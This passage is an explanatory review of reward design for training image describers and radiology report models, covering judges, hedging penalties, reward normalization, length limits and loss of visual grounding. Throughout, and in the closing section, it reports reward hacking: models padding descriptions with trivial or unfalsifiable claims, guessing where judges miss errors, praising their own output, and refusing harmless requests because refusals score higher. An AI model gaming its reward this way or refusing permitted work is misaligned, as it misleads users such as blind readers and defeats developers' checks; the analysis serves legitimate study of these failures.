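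r = 0.05·s_corr + 0.04·s_comp + 0.01·s_text.

A description with marks of 6, 5 and 9 gets 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.09, or 0.59. Unlike the *ClaimDiff-RL* formulas, this reward lets the judge decide how many marks to deduct for a mistake about a kettle.

### How much a weak reference can expose

The reference captions for VCap's first round of training came from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model about to be trained. Lu and colleagues offer a probability argument for why a model can learn from captions no better than its own.

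They imagine that an image has N facts, of which the reference states m. A description contains some false claims, e of them, and each one falls at random on a different fact. The judge notices a false claim only if it falls on a fact that the reference states. The probability that all e false claims escape is then

P = (N−m)/N · (N−m−1)/(N−1) · … · (N−m−e+1)/(N−e+1).

With 50 facts, ten of them in the reference, and three false claims, this gives

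40/50 · 39/49 · 38/48 = 0.50.

So all three go undetected about half the time. A similar product gives the chance that the description covers every fact in the reference. That chance is 8% if the description states 40 of the 50 facts correctly, and 31% if it states 45 correctly.

The argument is that both probabilities improve as the description gains true facts and loses false claims, whatever the size of the reference. A longer reference makes them improve faster, but a description with all the facts and no errors always scores best. This is correct, but it is also true of F1 and any other reward that rises with every true claim and falls with every false one. It doesn't show what a model should do when a claim is uncertain.

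For that we need the confidence threshold. Suppose the judge takes off one mark for each problem it confirms. With ten of 50 facts in the reference, a true claim has a 20% chance of filling in a fact that the judge would otherwise mark as missing, and a false claim has a 20% chance of being exposed. Stating a claim that is true with probability p pays when

0.2 · p · 0.04 > 0.2 · (1 − p) · 0.05,

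or when p is above 0.56. The 0.2 cancels out. A short reference misses most false claims, but it also gives no credit for most true ones, in the same proportion, so the threshold stays put. This supports the idea that a weak reference can be enough.

The cancellation depends on true and false claims being equally likely to concern facts in the reference. In real images they probably aren't, because models make mistakes about small, distant or partly hidden things, which a reference is likely to skip. If false claims concern facts in the reference only half as often as true ones, the threshold drops from 0.56 to 0.38, and guessing raises the expected reward. When the same model writes both texts, it may also mistake the same saucepan for a kettle in both, which leaves no conflict for the judge to settle.

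Additions don't fit the model well either. Every slot in it holds a real fact, so a wrong color clearly corresponds to a slot, but an invented kettle doesn't unless the reference says that the stove is empty. The actual judge may handle additions better than the formula, because its instructions also cover objects that aren't in the image. The judge also doesn't calculate any of these probabilities. It gives marks from 0 to 10, and a small error in a long description may not change them.

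### What the image adds

In VCap's first round of training, factuality on CapMAS rose from 76.3 to 81.5 and coverage from 71.3 to 74.0. For the second round, the trained model wrote new references and training started again from the original model, which brought factuality to 86.4. Precision on DeCapBench, the other benchmark, fell from 87.8 to 86.4 in the second round, although Lu and colleagues describe that round as an improvement on every measure. Both precision figures are above the original model's 82.7.

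A separate version for video did less well on correctness. One benchmark uses questions about a video to measure whether the description covers the answer and whether it gets it right. Coverage rose from 71.7% to 83.0% in the first round of training, and correct answers rose from 63.3% to 71.3%. The share of covered questions with a correct answer therefore fell from 88.2% to 86.0%. The paper attributes the higher error rate to the larger number of claims, each of which could be wrong. But the error rate is a share of the covered questions, so adding claims can't raise it unless the added claims are less reliable.

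Lu and colleagues repeated the first round of image training, removing one part of the reward at a time to see which parts mattered.

| Reward | CapMAS factuality | CapMAS coverage | DeCapBench precision | DeCapBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.25 | 71.30 | 82.73 | 55.61 |
| Full reward | 81.48 | 73.95 | 87.80 | 58.83 |
| No correctness mark | 76.03 | 73.34 | 86.96 | 58.64 |
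| No completeness mark | 80.98 | 72.94 | 87.91 | 55.26 |
| Judge without the reference | 76.27 | 70.24 | 85.80 | 53.24 |
| Judge without the image | 81.37 | 73.77 | 86.87 | 56.45 |

Without the correctness mark, factuality returned to its starting level on one benchmark, but precision on DeCapBench still rose by more than four points. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether the describer makes fewer errors only when the reward penalizes them. The completeness mark affected recall on both benchmarks, as expected.

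The most surprising result is in the last row, where the judge compared the two texts without seeing the image. Factuality was 81.37, practically the same as with the full reward. A judge that saw the image but no reference produced no gain in factuality. So nearly all the gain on this measure came from comparing the two texts, and adding the image, which is supposed to settle every conflict, made almost no difference. The image mattered more on DeCapBench, especially for recall.

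One possible explanation is self-consistency. The reference is effectively the same model's earlier attempt at describing the same picture. If the reference has "red cups" and the new description has "blue cups", at least one is wrong, and details that vary between attempts tend to be doubtful. Rewarding agreement would then discourage many errors without any check against the image, though it would not discourage errors the model makes every time.

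Training a model on the best of its own descriptions doesn't produce the same gains as reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues had the original model write eight descriptions per image, kept the one with the highest VCap reward, and trained the model to imitate it. Factuality rose by only 0.8 points, and precision on DeCapBench fell by 1.8. Repeated rounds of sampling and reinforcement evidently improved the model more than one round of selection.

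Some errors still get through. The paper follows one photograph of a flowering tree and a street through both rounds and finds no loss of correctness. But three pedestrians walk from left to right in the reference and from right to left in the description after the first round. One of the two must be wrong, and the judge could have checked the description against the reference.

### Moving the check to another stage

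Checking every claim during training takes a lot of computation, because the judge has to check several descriptions of each image. FeedQuill, by Ye and colleagues, who also developed DCScore, instead uses reward models trained to predict the outcome of these checks. One scores descriptions by their share of correct claims, another scores them by their number of claims, and training increases the sum of the two scores. With this training, a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model improved from 2.95 to 3.76 on the hallucination benchmark mmHal-V.

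The number of claims counts true and false ones alike, and this has an odd effect as descriptions grow. Take a simplified reward, the share of true claims plus 0.01 for every claim. If 90% of a description's claims are true so far, a new one raises the reward when its probability of being true is above

0.9 − 0.01 · (n + 1),

where n is the current number of claims. The threshold is 0.69 after 20 claims and 0.29 after 60. A false claim barely changes the share in a long text, while the bonus for adding it stays the same. FeedQuill's learned scores needn't behave exactly like this, but any reward that adds a share to a count has the same tendency.

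*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) uses the image before scoring starts. Five vision-language models from different families describe it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compares their descriptions with one from the model being trained. A detail counts as accurate if at least three of the five mention it. Gemini then turns the shortcomings it finds in the trained model's description into pass/fail criteria weighted 1, 2 or 3, such as a requirement to quote the writing on a cake. During training, a small text-only model checks new descriptions against these criteria, and the reward is the weighted share they pass.

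For the kitchen, the criteria might be that the description mentions the cat, calls the cups red and doesn't mention a kettle. A description that meets all three gets the full reward even if it also mentions a microwave that isn't there, because the judge isn't given the image and no criterion covers microwaves.

Requiring votes from three of the five models filters out mistakes that only one model makes. If each model had a 20% chance of making a particular mistake, independently, three or more would make it about 6% of the time. Since models often misread the same details, the real figure could be closer to 20%, and in those cases a description would have to repeat the mistake to meet the criteria.

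GPT-4.1, judging in place of readers, preferred the descriptions written after training. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against its untrained version by 20.8 points on one dataset and 14.4 on another. The trained model also had the lowest hallucination penalty in a blind ranking that included models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained smaller models using a single score from 0 to 10, given by a judge that had a reference caption. Those models learned to praise their own descriptions, and in one setting the 3-billion-parameter model won only 7.8% of contests against its untrained version.

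*SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rewards corrections. The model writes a description and then revises it. A program breaks both versions into objects, attributes and relations to find what the revision added and removed. Removing the kettle and adding the cat should earn a high reward, and removing the sink a low one. This gives more information about individual claims than a preference between two whole texts, and Zhang and colleagues report clearly better descriptions than with DPO. However, if the reward measured only improvement, the model could write a worse first draft so that it had more to correct.

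### What the describer can still exploit

A model can easily raise any reward that measures the share of points it gets right by adding trivial claims. With equal weights, the kitchen description earned an actor-only reward of 0, because it was wrong on all five points of difference. Suppose it adds 15 true details about tiles, handles and shadows, and the judge lists each one as a difference. It is now wrong on five points out of 20, so its reward is 0.75, even though it still includes the kettle and omits the cat. CCCaption's correctness score has the same weakness, since a description with five safe statements gets a perfect score. VCap instructs its judge to pay more attention to main subjects than to background details, which should help if the judge follows the instruction.

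False claims about things the reference doesn't mention are harder to catch. A judge with access to the image can in principle catch them, and both *ClaimDiff-RL* and VCap instruct it to. But a reference directs attention to what it mentions, and a model that has learned to describe those things accurately can still add a nonexistent calendar on the back wall. Fixed criteria and object lists don't protect against false claims about anything they leave out.

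Errors that the judge misses also go unpenalized. Suppose it catches 90% of false objects but only 20% of false statements about left and right, and never flags a true claim. If every claim it accepts earns one point and every claim it flags loses one, the earlier formula for an imperfect judge gives a threshold of 0.44 for naming an object. There is no threshold for stating a position, because even a random guess has a positive expected reward. A describer trained this way could become quite careful about naming a kettle without getting any better at saying which side of the stove it is on.

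*ClaimDiff-RL* suggests using several judges, along with deliberate attempts to fool them and regular checks by people. Adding judges would improve detection slowly. Two judges that each independently catch 20% of false claims about position would together catch 36%, and it would take four to catch more than half. With four, guessing would lower the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 0.15, so a random choice between left and right would still raise it. If the judges tend to miss the same errors, even four may not catch more than half.

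## Balancing correctness against completeness, length, fluency and style

Even if a judge caught every error, developers would still have to decide how heavily to penalize an invented object compared with an omitted one or a clumsy sentence. They set this balance through the size of the penalties, how they combine several rewards, limits on length and the strength of the KL penalty.

### What a false claim costs compared with an omission

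The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* rates the severity of each error as 1 for style or tone, 2 for missing or incomplete details, or 3 for false claims. Each level has its own weight in the reward, and three training runs differed only in these weights.

| Weights for severity 1, 2 and 3 | False claims per description | Missing facts per description | Errors beyond those in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
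| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The first two counts come from the 160 test images with human captions. The last comes from 3,000 other images and subtracts the number of errors in Gemini's own caption.

As the weights rose, false claims became rarer and missing facts more common. The first increase removed 0.58 false claims per description and added 0.27 missing facts. The second removed another 0.28 and added 0.16, but with 160 images these smaller changes could be due to chance. The highest weights gave the fewest false claims and missing facts combined (2.24 per description, compared with 2.36 for the middle weights and 2.67 for the lowest), but the middle weights did best in the larger test.

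Such small changes in the weights can matter because they change the price of guessing. Suppose the reference mentions a detail that the describer isn't sure about. Leaving it out costs w₂, and getting it wrong costs w₃. If the describer's guess is right with probability p, guessing costs less on average when

p > 1 − w₂/w₃.

With equal weights the threshold is zero, so a guess about such a detail never costs more than silence. It rises to 0.22 with the second set of weights and only to 0.25 with the third, which fits the larger drop in false claims between the first two runs. (This ignores the small effect of each error on the number of differences by which the formula divides.)

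### "Possibly a kettle"

A describer can hedge instead of stating a detail outright or leaving it out. "Possibly a kettle" and "a kettle or a saucepan" are hard to call false, so hedging carries little risk, and a lenient judge gives credit for it.

*ClaimDiff-RL* discourages this in two ways. The judge has instructions to count a hedge as an error when the image clearly supports a definite claim, but to accept it when the image itself is ambiguous. A program then counts phrases such as "possibly", "appears", "roughly" and "hard to tell", and multiplies the reward by

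exp(−0.1 · max(0, n − f)),

where n is the number of such phrases and f is an allowance of one for every full 90 words. A description of 200 words can therefore contain two hedges at no cost. With five, the program multiplies the reward by exp(−0.3), or 0.74, so a reward of 0.80 falls to 0.59.

With this penalty, hedges fell from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words. In a 250-word description, that is a drop from about four hedges to two. Two is also the allowance at that length, so the describer seems to have kept roughly as many as it could without a penalty. False claims hardly changed (1.60 without the penalty and 1.52 with it), nor did missing facts (0.76 and 0.80). The describer apparently didn't replace its hedges with many false statements, at least not ones that the judge noticed.

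Some of the lost hedges may have been warranted. The program counts phrases without using the image, so it penalizes "possibly a kettle" equally for a blurred photograph and a sharp one. The judge does use the image, but its rule depends on how clear the image is, not on how reliably the describer identifies the object. Suppose Gemini can clearly identify a shape as a kettle, while the describer identifies such shapes correctly only 60% of the time. "Possibly a kettle" then accurately conveys the describer's uncertainty, but the rule counts it as an error. The describer gets a higher reward for stating the kettle flatly or leaving it out, and a reader can't tell a flat statement that is 60% reliable from one that is 99% reliable. A better rule would check whether claims with "possibly" are true about as often as the word suggests. This requires many images, since no single image can show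 whether a 60% estimate was right.

Hedges are also useful only if readers take them into account. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2016) with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users. Each participant received ten tweets with automatic captions. Some captions stressed the chance that they were right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others stressed the chance that they were wrong.

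When a caption didn't fit the tweet, people who received the warnings about error trusted it less (1.8 compared with 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found it less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 compared with 3.8 out of 5). The lower trust was appropriate because all the captions in this group were at least partly wrong. When a caption did fit, the same kind of warning made people rate it slightly more helpful (4.0 compared with 3.8). Results did not differ significantly between percentages and ordinary words.

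These effects are small, and each warning covered a whole caption, so readers couldn't tell which detail was doubtful. The stated confidence was also sometimes badly wrong, as when the system reported 98% confidence that a picture of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse. Encouraging a model to hedge will help readers little unless it hedges on the details it is likely to get wrong.

### Separate rewards for facts and language

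Developers can also reward several qualities at once. *BalCapRL* combines rewards for correctness (precision), coverage of a reference caption (recall) and language quality. For the language reward, a judge rates clarity, fluency and coherence from 1 to 10, ignoring whether the text is true.

The precision reward counts only true claims about things a person could point to, so "a red door" and "sign reads STOP" can pass, while "adds depth", "happy" and "family" fail even if viewers would agree. This rule had one of the largest effects in the study. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B without it lowered the model's DCScore from 43.3 to 39.2 and its CapArena score from −34.0 to −85.7. Training with the full method raised them to 52.0 and −12.0.

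Given a photograph of three stone blocks, the describer trained without the rule wrote at length about harmony, balance and "a sense of calm and tranquility". The one trained with the rule gave the shape and position of each block, though it also called them ancient. Remarks about atmosphere are hard to prove false, so a describer can add them to raise its share of accepted claims, as it could with trivial details.

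The rule discourages some inferences that are useful to readers. Someone who can't see a family photograph may well want to know that the people look happy. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their reward undervalues reasonable inferences. For evaluation they use a looser version, which accepts a claim if a person could point to the evidence for it, such as puddles as evidence that "the road is wet".

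### Normalizing each reward before adding them

When there are several rewards, standard GRPO adds them up for each description and then compares the totals within the group. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalizes each reward separately, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then adds the results and normalizes again across the whole training batch. Ye and colleagues use this method for their three rewards.

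They illustrate the difference using two descriptions with rewards of (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18). If the first number is precision and the second is recall, the first description covers most of the facts but is mostly false, while the second is mostly true but leaves out most of the facts. Their total rewards are almost the same, at 1.05 and 1.00.

Suppose the group has a third description with a total of 1.20. With equal weights, its advantage before the final batch step depends on the method as follows.

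| Precision and recall of the third description | Advantage if the rewards are added first | Advantage with separate normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 and 0.25 | 1.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 and 0.95 | 1.37 | 0.23 |

Adding the rewards before normalizing gives all three cases the same advantage, because only the total counts. Normalizing each reward separately gives the balanced description the largest advantage. An extreme score on one reward also increases that reward's standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation reduces the gain from that score.

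However, normalizing the rewards separately doesn't always distinguish more between descriptions. If the two original descriptions are alone in the group, each is better on one reward and worse on the other, so both get an advantage of zero. Adding the rewards before normalizing would turn the difference of 0.05 between them into advantages of +1 and −1, so a very small difference would strongly affect training.

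The method also keeps one reward from dominating another. If recall varies by 0.20 within a group and precision by only 0.02, the total depends mostly on recall. Normalizing them separately gives both the same spread, so the developer's weights determine how much each one counts. However, small accidental differences in precision then count as much as large real differences in recall.

Adding the rewards before normalizing them produced a model that did worse than the untrained one on all three benchmarks. Its DCScore was 38.0, its CaptionQA score fell from 70.0 to 67.0, and its CapArena score was −71.8. This was a single comparison, and the other settings may have suited separate normalization better. Adding rewards can work, since Lu and colleagues improved both the factuality and coverage of VCap by training it on a plain sum of three scores.

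### Limits on length

A precision reward encourages short descriptions and a recall reward encourages long ones. Ye and colleagues therefore set the language reward to zero unless the description has between half and twice as many tokens as the reference caption. Within this range, length doesn't affect the reward directly, so the describer can learn whatever length scores best on the other rewards. Ye and colleagues compared this limit with others using Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

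| Permitted length relative to the reference | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| No limit | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| At most 3 times | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 | 80 |
| 0.5 to 1 times | 46.1 | 74.0 | −17.7 | 121 |
| 0.5 to 2 times | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 | 203 |
| 0.5 to 3 times | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 | 313 |
| 0.5 to 4 times | 55.4 | 75.9 | −54.0 | 322 |

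Without a minimum length, the descriptions shrank to a length of about 80 and DCScore fell below its starting level, even though the reward included recall. Raising the maximum length improved DCScore but made the CapArena result much worse, so the choice of maximum partly determines which benchmark the describer will do well on. A more conventional penalty, which grows steadily as a description moves outside the permitted range, gave a DCScore of 52.7 but an average length of only 90.

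The CapArena scores are noisy. The version with the range of 0.5 to 2 has a score of −19.0 in one part of the paper and −12.0 in another, although its DCScore and length are the same in both. Differences of this size therefore don't support any conclusion.

For their main results, Ye and colleagues gave precision a weight of 0.1 and the other two rewards 0.3 each. Three models improved on all three benchmarks.

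| Describer | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.0 → 36.6 | 46.4 → 55.4 | −94.0 → −65.0 | 74 → 124 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.3 → 50.8 | 70.0 → 75.0 | −34.0 → −3.8 | 131 → 175 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0 → 53.4 | 74.9 → 79.1 | 13.7 → 28.5 | 136 → 192 |

The exact weight of the precision reward mattered little as long as it wasn't zero. For the 3B model, DCScore was 41.2 with a weight of zero and between 50.8 and 52.8 with weights from 0.1 to 0.4. A stronger judge didn't help this model, since its DCScore was also 50.8 when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o-mini.

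Removing the recall reward lowered DCScore only from 52.0 to 51.8. The minimum length may already ensure most of the coverage that this reward encourages, because a model that has to fill a certain length with true, visible facts will mention many of the important ones anyway. Using older GPT-4V captions as references gave a DCScore of 46.8, so a recall reward based on poor references can apparently do more harm than having no recall reward.

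DCScore combines correctness with completeness, so in these results a gain in one could hide a loss in the other. The model trained with *BalCapRL* still invents some details. In the photograph of a pigeon on a statue, it described gloves on the stone hand, as CapRL's model had.

### The strength of the KL penalty

A strong KL penalty preserves the starting model's errors and omissions. Weakening it lets the describer correct them, but also lets it adopt any padding that the reward favors. Ye and colleagues removed the penalty because training was more stable without it, but they don't report how this affected accuracy. Developers who weaken or drop the penalty need other safeguards against padding, such as a length gate or a rule against remarks about atmosphere.

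### Rewards for style

The language reward in *BalCapRL* seems to have reduced factual content only slightly. DCScore was 52.0 with it and 53.4 without it. Even this difference may come from length, since descriptions without the language reward were nearly twice as long.

Rewards for engagement, emotion or a persona could do more damage, because an invented detail can itself improve the style. "A kettle steaming on the stove" makes a kitchen sound livelier whether or not there is a kettle. If a vivid detail earns a bonus b regardless of its truth, the confidence threshold for including it falls from c/(g + c) to

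(c − b) / (g + c).

If a model gains 1 point for a true claim and loses 1 for a false one, adding a claim raises its expected reward when the claim's probability of being true is above 0.5. A bonus of 0.4 for every claim, true or false, lowers that threshold to 0.3. A higher penalty for false claims can offset the bonus, but only for errors the judge catches.

The description of the stone blocks is a mild example of how stylish prose can make a description less accurate or complete. Its remarks about harmony and tranquility mainly caused omissions, because they took up space that could have gone to cracks, sizes and positions. But the describer wrote about atmosphere because the precision check accepted such remarks, and it received no reward for charm or emotion. To measure the effect of such a reward, researchers would have to train the same describer with and without it and count the false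 claims and omissions in both versions' descriptions.

### What blind readers prefer

The right balance also depends on the reader. Before their experiment with 100 people, MacLeod and colleagues observed six blind Twitter users going through 14 tweets with automatic captions, four of which were completely wrong. They then asked the participants whether they would prefer more information that was sometimes wrong or less information that was reliable.

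One participant accepted some risk of error because he expected most captions to be fairly accurate. Another preferred less information if she could rely on it when sharing a picture. A third was surprised by how wrong the captions could be but still wanted more detail, so he could decide for himself what to trust.

His argument assumes that readers can spot the errors, and the participants rarely did. One tweet, about people who think our best days are behind us, had a picture of Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage. The caption described a man doing a skateboard trick and added that the system was not confident. One woman, who had said she trusted captions only about half the time, made sense of the caption and the tweet together by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She said she would probably have retweeted it.

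Six people can't show how common each preference is. The captions were single sentences from a 2016 system, so "more information" meant something different than it would for a modern 200-word description. Rohrbach and colleagues cite the study as evidence that preferences vary, and point to a movie-description contest in which human judges cared more about correctness than about specific detail. But those judges were only rating the descriptions and didn't have to depend on them.

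The right balance may vary even for a single reader. Many people in the survey by Garg and colleagues would rely on AI to read a medication label. A description of the label has to include the dose and get it right, while the color of the box hardly matters.

A model can give a short, reliable description first and let the reader ask for more. But the follow-up answers must be just as accurate, and in the two-week study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, more than a fifth of them were wrong.

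### Radiology reports

Chest X-ray reports are a useful comparison because doctors largely agree on which facts matter. The program CheXbert extracts 14 labels from a report, including fractures, pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Researchers can then calculate an F1 score by comparing the labels from a model's report with those from a radiologist's. Radiologists also routinely state what is absent, as in "There is no pneumothorax" (air around the lung). A doctor may therefore assume that an unmentioned finding is absent, which makes an omission almost as misleading as a false claim.

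In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two X-ray models on preferences without new judgments from radiologists. Each model wrote four reports per case. An automatic measure compared them with the radiologist's report, and the best and worst formed a pair for DPO or a related method. The measure was either GREEN, which uses a language model to look for clinical agreement and errors, or BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity.

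After training with GREEN, the older of the two models wrote reports averaging 140.2 words, up from 55.8. Most of the added length was repetition, although the preferred reports in the training pairs were only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones. Hein and colleagues then penalized any report longer than the radiologist's by dividing its GREEN score by the ratio of its length to the radiologist's. For example, a report 1.5 times as long with a score of 0.36 would get 0.24. They kept the original pairs and used the adjusted score only to choose among training settings, but this still reduced the average to 68.7 words.

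The newer model's pairs differed more in length, by 19.3%, yet its reports grew only from 46.8 to 60.9 words. That brought them close to the radiologists' average of 58.4, so longer text isn't always a sign of reward hacking.

With the length-adjusted settings, DPO raised the older model's average CheXbert F1 from 47.9 to 51.4 when the pairs were chosen using GREEN, and to 53.7 with BERTScore. Surprisingly, BERTScore, a general measure, did better than GREEN, a clinical one. Hein and colleagues suggest that the model had exploited GREEN more. GREEN did better for the newer model, whose F1 went from 55.1 before training to 56.4 with GREEN and 55.0 with BERTScore. Both models' average performance on six other X-ray tasks stayed about the same.

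One of the improved reports also describes an area of the lung that "could be due to atelectasis although infection is not excluded". Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung. The phrase list in *ClaimDiff-RL* would count "could be" against the description, but the hedge is useful here because it shows the doctor which possibilities remain open.

Radiologists' reports leave out findings too, and a model can learn to do the same. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) compares several ways of training a model called LLaVA-Rad. "Positive-unlabeled" means that a finding mentioned in a report is present, but an unmentioned one may be present or absent. For atelectasis on one dataset, training the model to imitate the reports lowered F1 from 0.728 to 0.633. Ordinary DPO left it at 0.730, the paper's own version of DPO raised it to 0.743, and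 GRPO with a radiology measure as the reward raised it to 0.742. Imitation still gave the best scores for overlap with the radiologists' wording, so a developer who relied on those scores would have chosen the model that missed the most findings.

*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) criticizes ordinary DPO for not singling out the clinically meaningful differences between the two reports in a preference pair. The reports can differ in one clinical finding and in dozens of words that have no clinical meaning.

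Developers can let users set the balance after training. *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization* (2024) trains one model that takes two weights as an extra input, one for overlap with the radiologist's wording and one for clinical findings. The user can change them for each report. A similar control for image descriptions could let a blind reader ask for caution with a medicine bottle and more detail with a holiday photograph.

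### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Several methods, including the first round of VCap, have improved correctness and completeness together. This is consistent with the trade-off in the runs with different severity weights, because a model can improve on both as long as it still leaves out things it recognizes well and mentions things it is unsure about.

Suppose the describer is 99% sure of the stove, 95% sure of the sink, 90% sure of the cat, 85% sure of the window and 40% sure of the kettle, and that these estimates are accurate. A description with the stove, the sink and the kettle has an expected correctness of 0.78. Replacing the kettle with the cat raises this to 0.95 and also makes the description more complete. Adding the window further increases completeness but lowers expected correctness to 0.92. From this point on, the describer can improve correctness or completeness only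 by reducing the other.

How much a model can improve without such a loss depends on how poorly it selects facts at the start. The CAPability results suggest that there is often plenty of room for better selection, since models could answer many questions about details missing from their own descriptions. Once a model includes the facts it can identify reliably and leaves out the rest, it can improve further only by recognizing more of what is in the image.

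## How reward training can weaken a model's use of the image

Better selection of facts helps only while the model's words still depend on the image. A model may report what it perceives less faithfully, writing "kettle" even when it recognizes that the stove is empty, because such details tend to earn reward. It may also lose grounding and write "kettle" because the word often follows "stove", whatever the image shows.

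A direct question can help show whether a model is misreporting what is in an image or not using the image. If the model mentions a kettle in a kitchen without one, but answers "no" when asked whether there is a kettle, it has the information and misreports it. If it answers "yes" both for a kitchen with a kettle and for a copy with the kettle edited out, it isn't using the image for that detail. Word probabilities give a finer measure. Suppose the model gives "kettle" a probability of 0.40 when the kitchen has a kettle and 0.38 when it doesn't. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.05, so the image hardly affects the word choice. With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.05, the logarithm would be 2.8, indicating a much larger effect.

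### A test that requires looking

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, built a grounding test from 600 pairs of coordinate plots. Both plots in a pair come with the same question about a named point, such as "What is the x-coordinate of point K8?", but one fact differs, so the correct answers differ too. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly:

pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ C_a · C_b.

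Here N is the number of pairs, and C_a and C_b are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that ignores the plots and always gives its most probable answer will answer both questions in a pair the same way, so it must get at least one wrong and its score is zero.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for 400 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Half the reward was for the correct answer and half for the correct format. In two runs, accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 0.175 to 0.436 and 0.453, while the grounding score fell from 0.455 to 0.407 and 0.413. The drops in grounding score amount to about 29 and 25 pairs. Both are larger than chance would explain, though the second is only just large enough.

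Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, the number of correct answers on the benchmark rose by only three, but the answers to 137 of the 601 problems switched between right and wrong.

These runs don't show what caused the loss. The image encoder was trainable, so it may have started to extract less from the plots, or the language model may have started to use less of the encoder's output.

### Training on grey images

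Ye, Jiang and colleagues tested how much of the improvement required pictures. They trained the same model for 100 steps with a frozen encoder, once with the real diagrams and once with a plain grey canvas in place of each diagram, and kept the questions and reward the same. The table gives the starting scores and the changes, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Geometry, real diagrams | Geometry, grey canvas in the test | Reading a marked point | Finding a named point (grounding) |
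|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 0.090 | 0.320 | 0.455 |
| Real diagrams | +0.238 | +0.019 | +0.143 | +0.018 |
| Grey canvas | +0.125 | +0.014 | +0.138 | −0.028 |

The model trained on grey images gained about half as much on geometry as the model trained on real diagrams, even though it saw no diagrams in training. Better formatting can't explain this, because the proportion was about the same on problems where the untrained model already gave a readable answer. Both trained models still needed the real diagrams in the test. A drop in accuracy without the image therefore shows that a model uses the image, but not that training made it better at using it.

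The grey-trained model's small loss on the grounding test occurred with a frozen encoder, so changes to the language model alone can cause at least some loss of grounding. Each of the three runs lost 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, mostly the same ones. All three runs went from right to wrong on 40 individual plots, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. At least one model trained on real diagrams also gave that answer on 29 of those 39, so the training images can't be the source of these errors.

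The 7-billion-parameter version did better. Training on real diagrams raised its grounding score by 0.035, from 0.768. Grey training raised the score by 0.012, which could be due to chance, but still produced 78% of the gain on geometry. The larger model trained for only 100 steps with a frozen encoder, so the comparison with the 400-step runs doesn't show that size protects against the loss.

### Making the picture necessary

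The text of a geometry problem often gives a model enough information to earn reward without using the diagram. Ye, Jiang and colleagues therefore wrote questions whose text reveals almost nothing about the picture, such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Without the picture, the untrained 7B model was right on 0.3% of its attempts.

Standard GRPO on these questions raised the model's accuracy on crowded plots, which had 20 points each, from 0.425 to 0.875. It also raised the model's score on the separate grounding test from 0.768 to 0.948. After 30 steps, training on real plots had raised the grounding score by 0.162, while training on grey ones had raised it by 0.002. Because the encoder was frozen, the language model received the same visual information as before and learned to use more of it.

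Adding a caption of each plot to the training prompts cut the gain on crowded plots from 0.323 to 0.120. The images and the reward stayed the same, but the model could now read many answers from the text. Training on constructed questions alone lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks. A mix of one-third constructed questions and two-thirds ordinary ones avoided that drop and gave over 80% of the full gain.

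The request "Describe this image" reveals even less about the image than these questions do, so a model at first gains little by ignoring the image. But as the description grows, the text already written can hint at what else the image contains, as an informative question does. If reward training weakens grounding in descriptions, the effect should appear mainly in later details, and mainly with rewards that don't check those details against the image. This prediction is based on the experiments on answers, which did not test it.

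### Rewards for mentioning evidence

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied responses that explain themselves, which makes them somewhat more like descriptions. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, mainly to decide whether to answer or refuse a request that comes with an image. They distinguish three kinds of reward hacking:

- In decision hacking, the model refuses harmless requests because refusals earn more.
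- In evidence hacking, it names visual details to collect a bonus, without support from the image.
- In reward-form hacking, it repeats a high-scoring template whatever the input.

The simplest reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. A second also gave credit for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added credit for keywords describing visual evidence and a penalty for hallucination. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged what share of the responses showed reward hacking. These are the results for clear-cut requests.

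| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With answer and evidence keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

On ambiguous requests, the rates for the 2B model were 48.1%, 30.6% and 36.7%.

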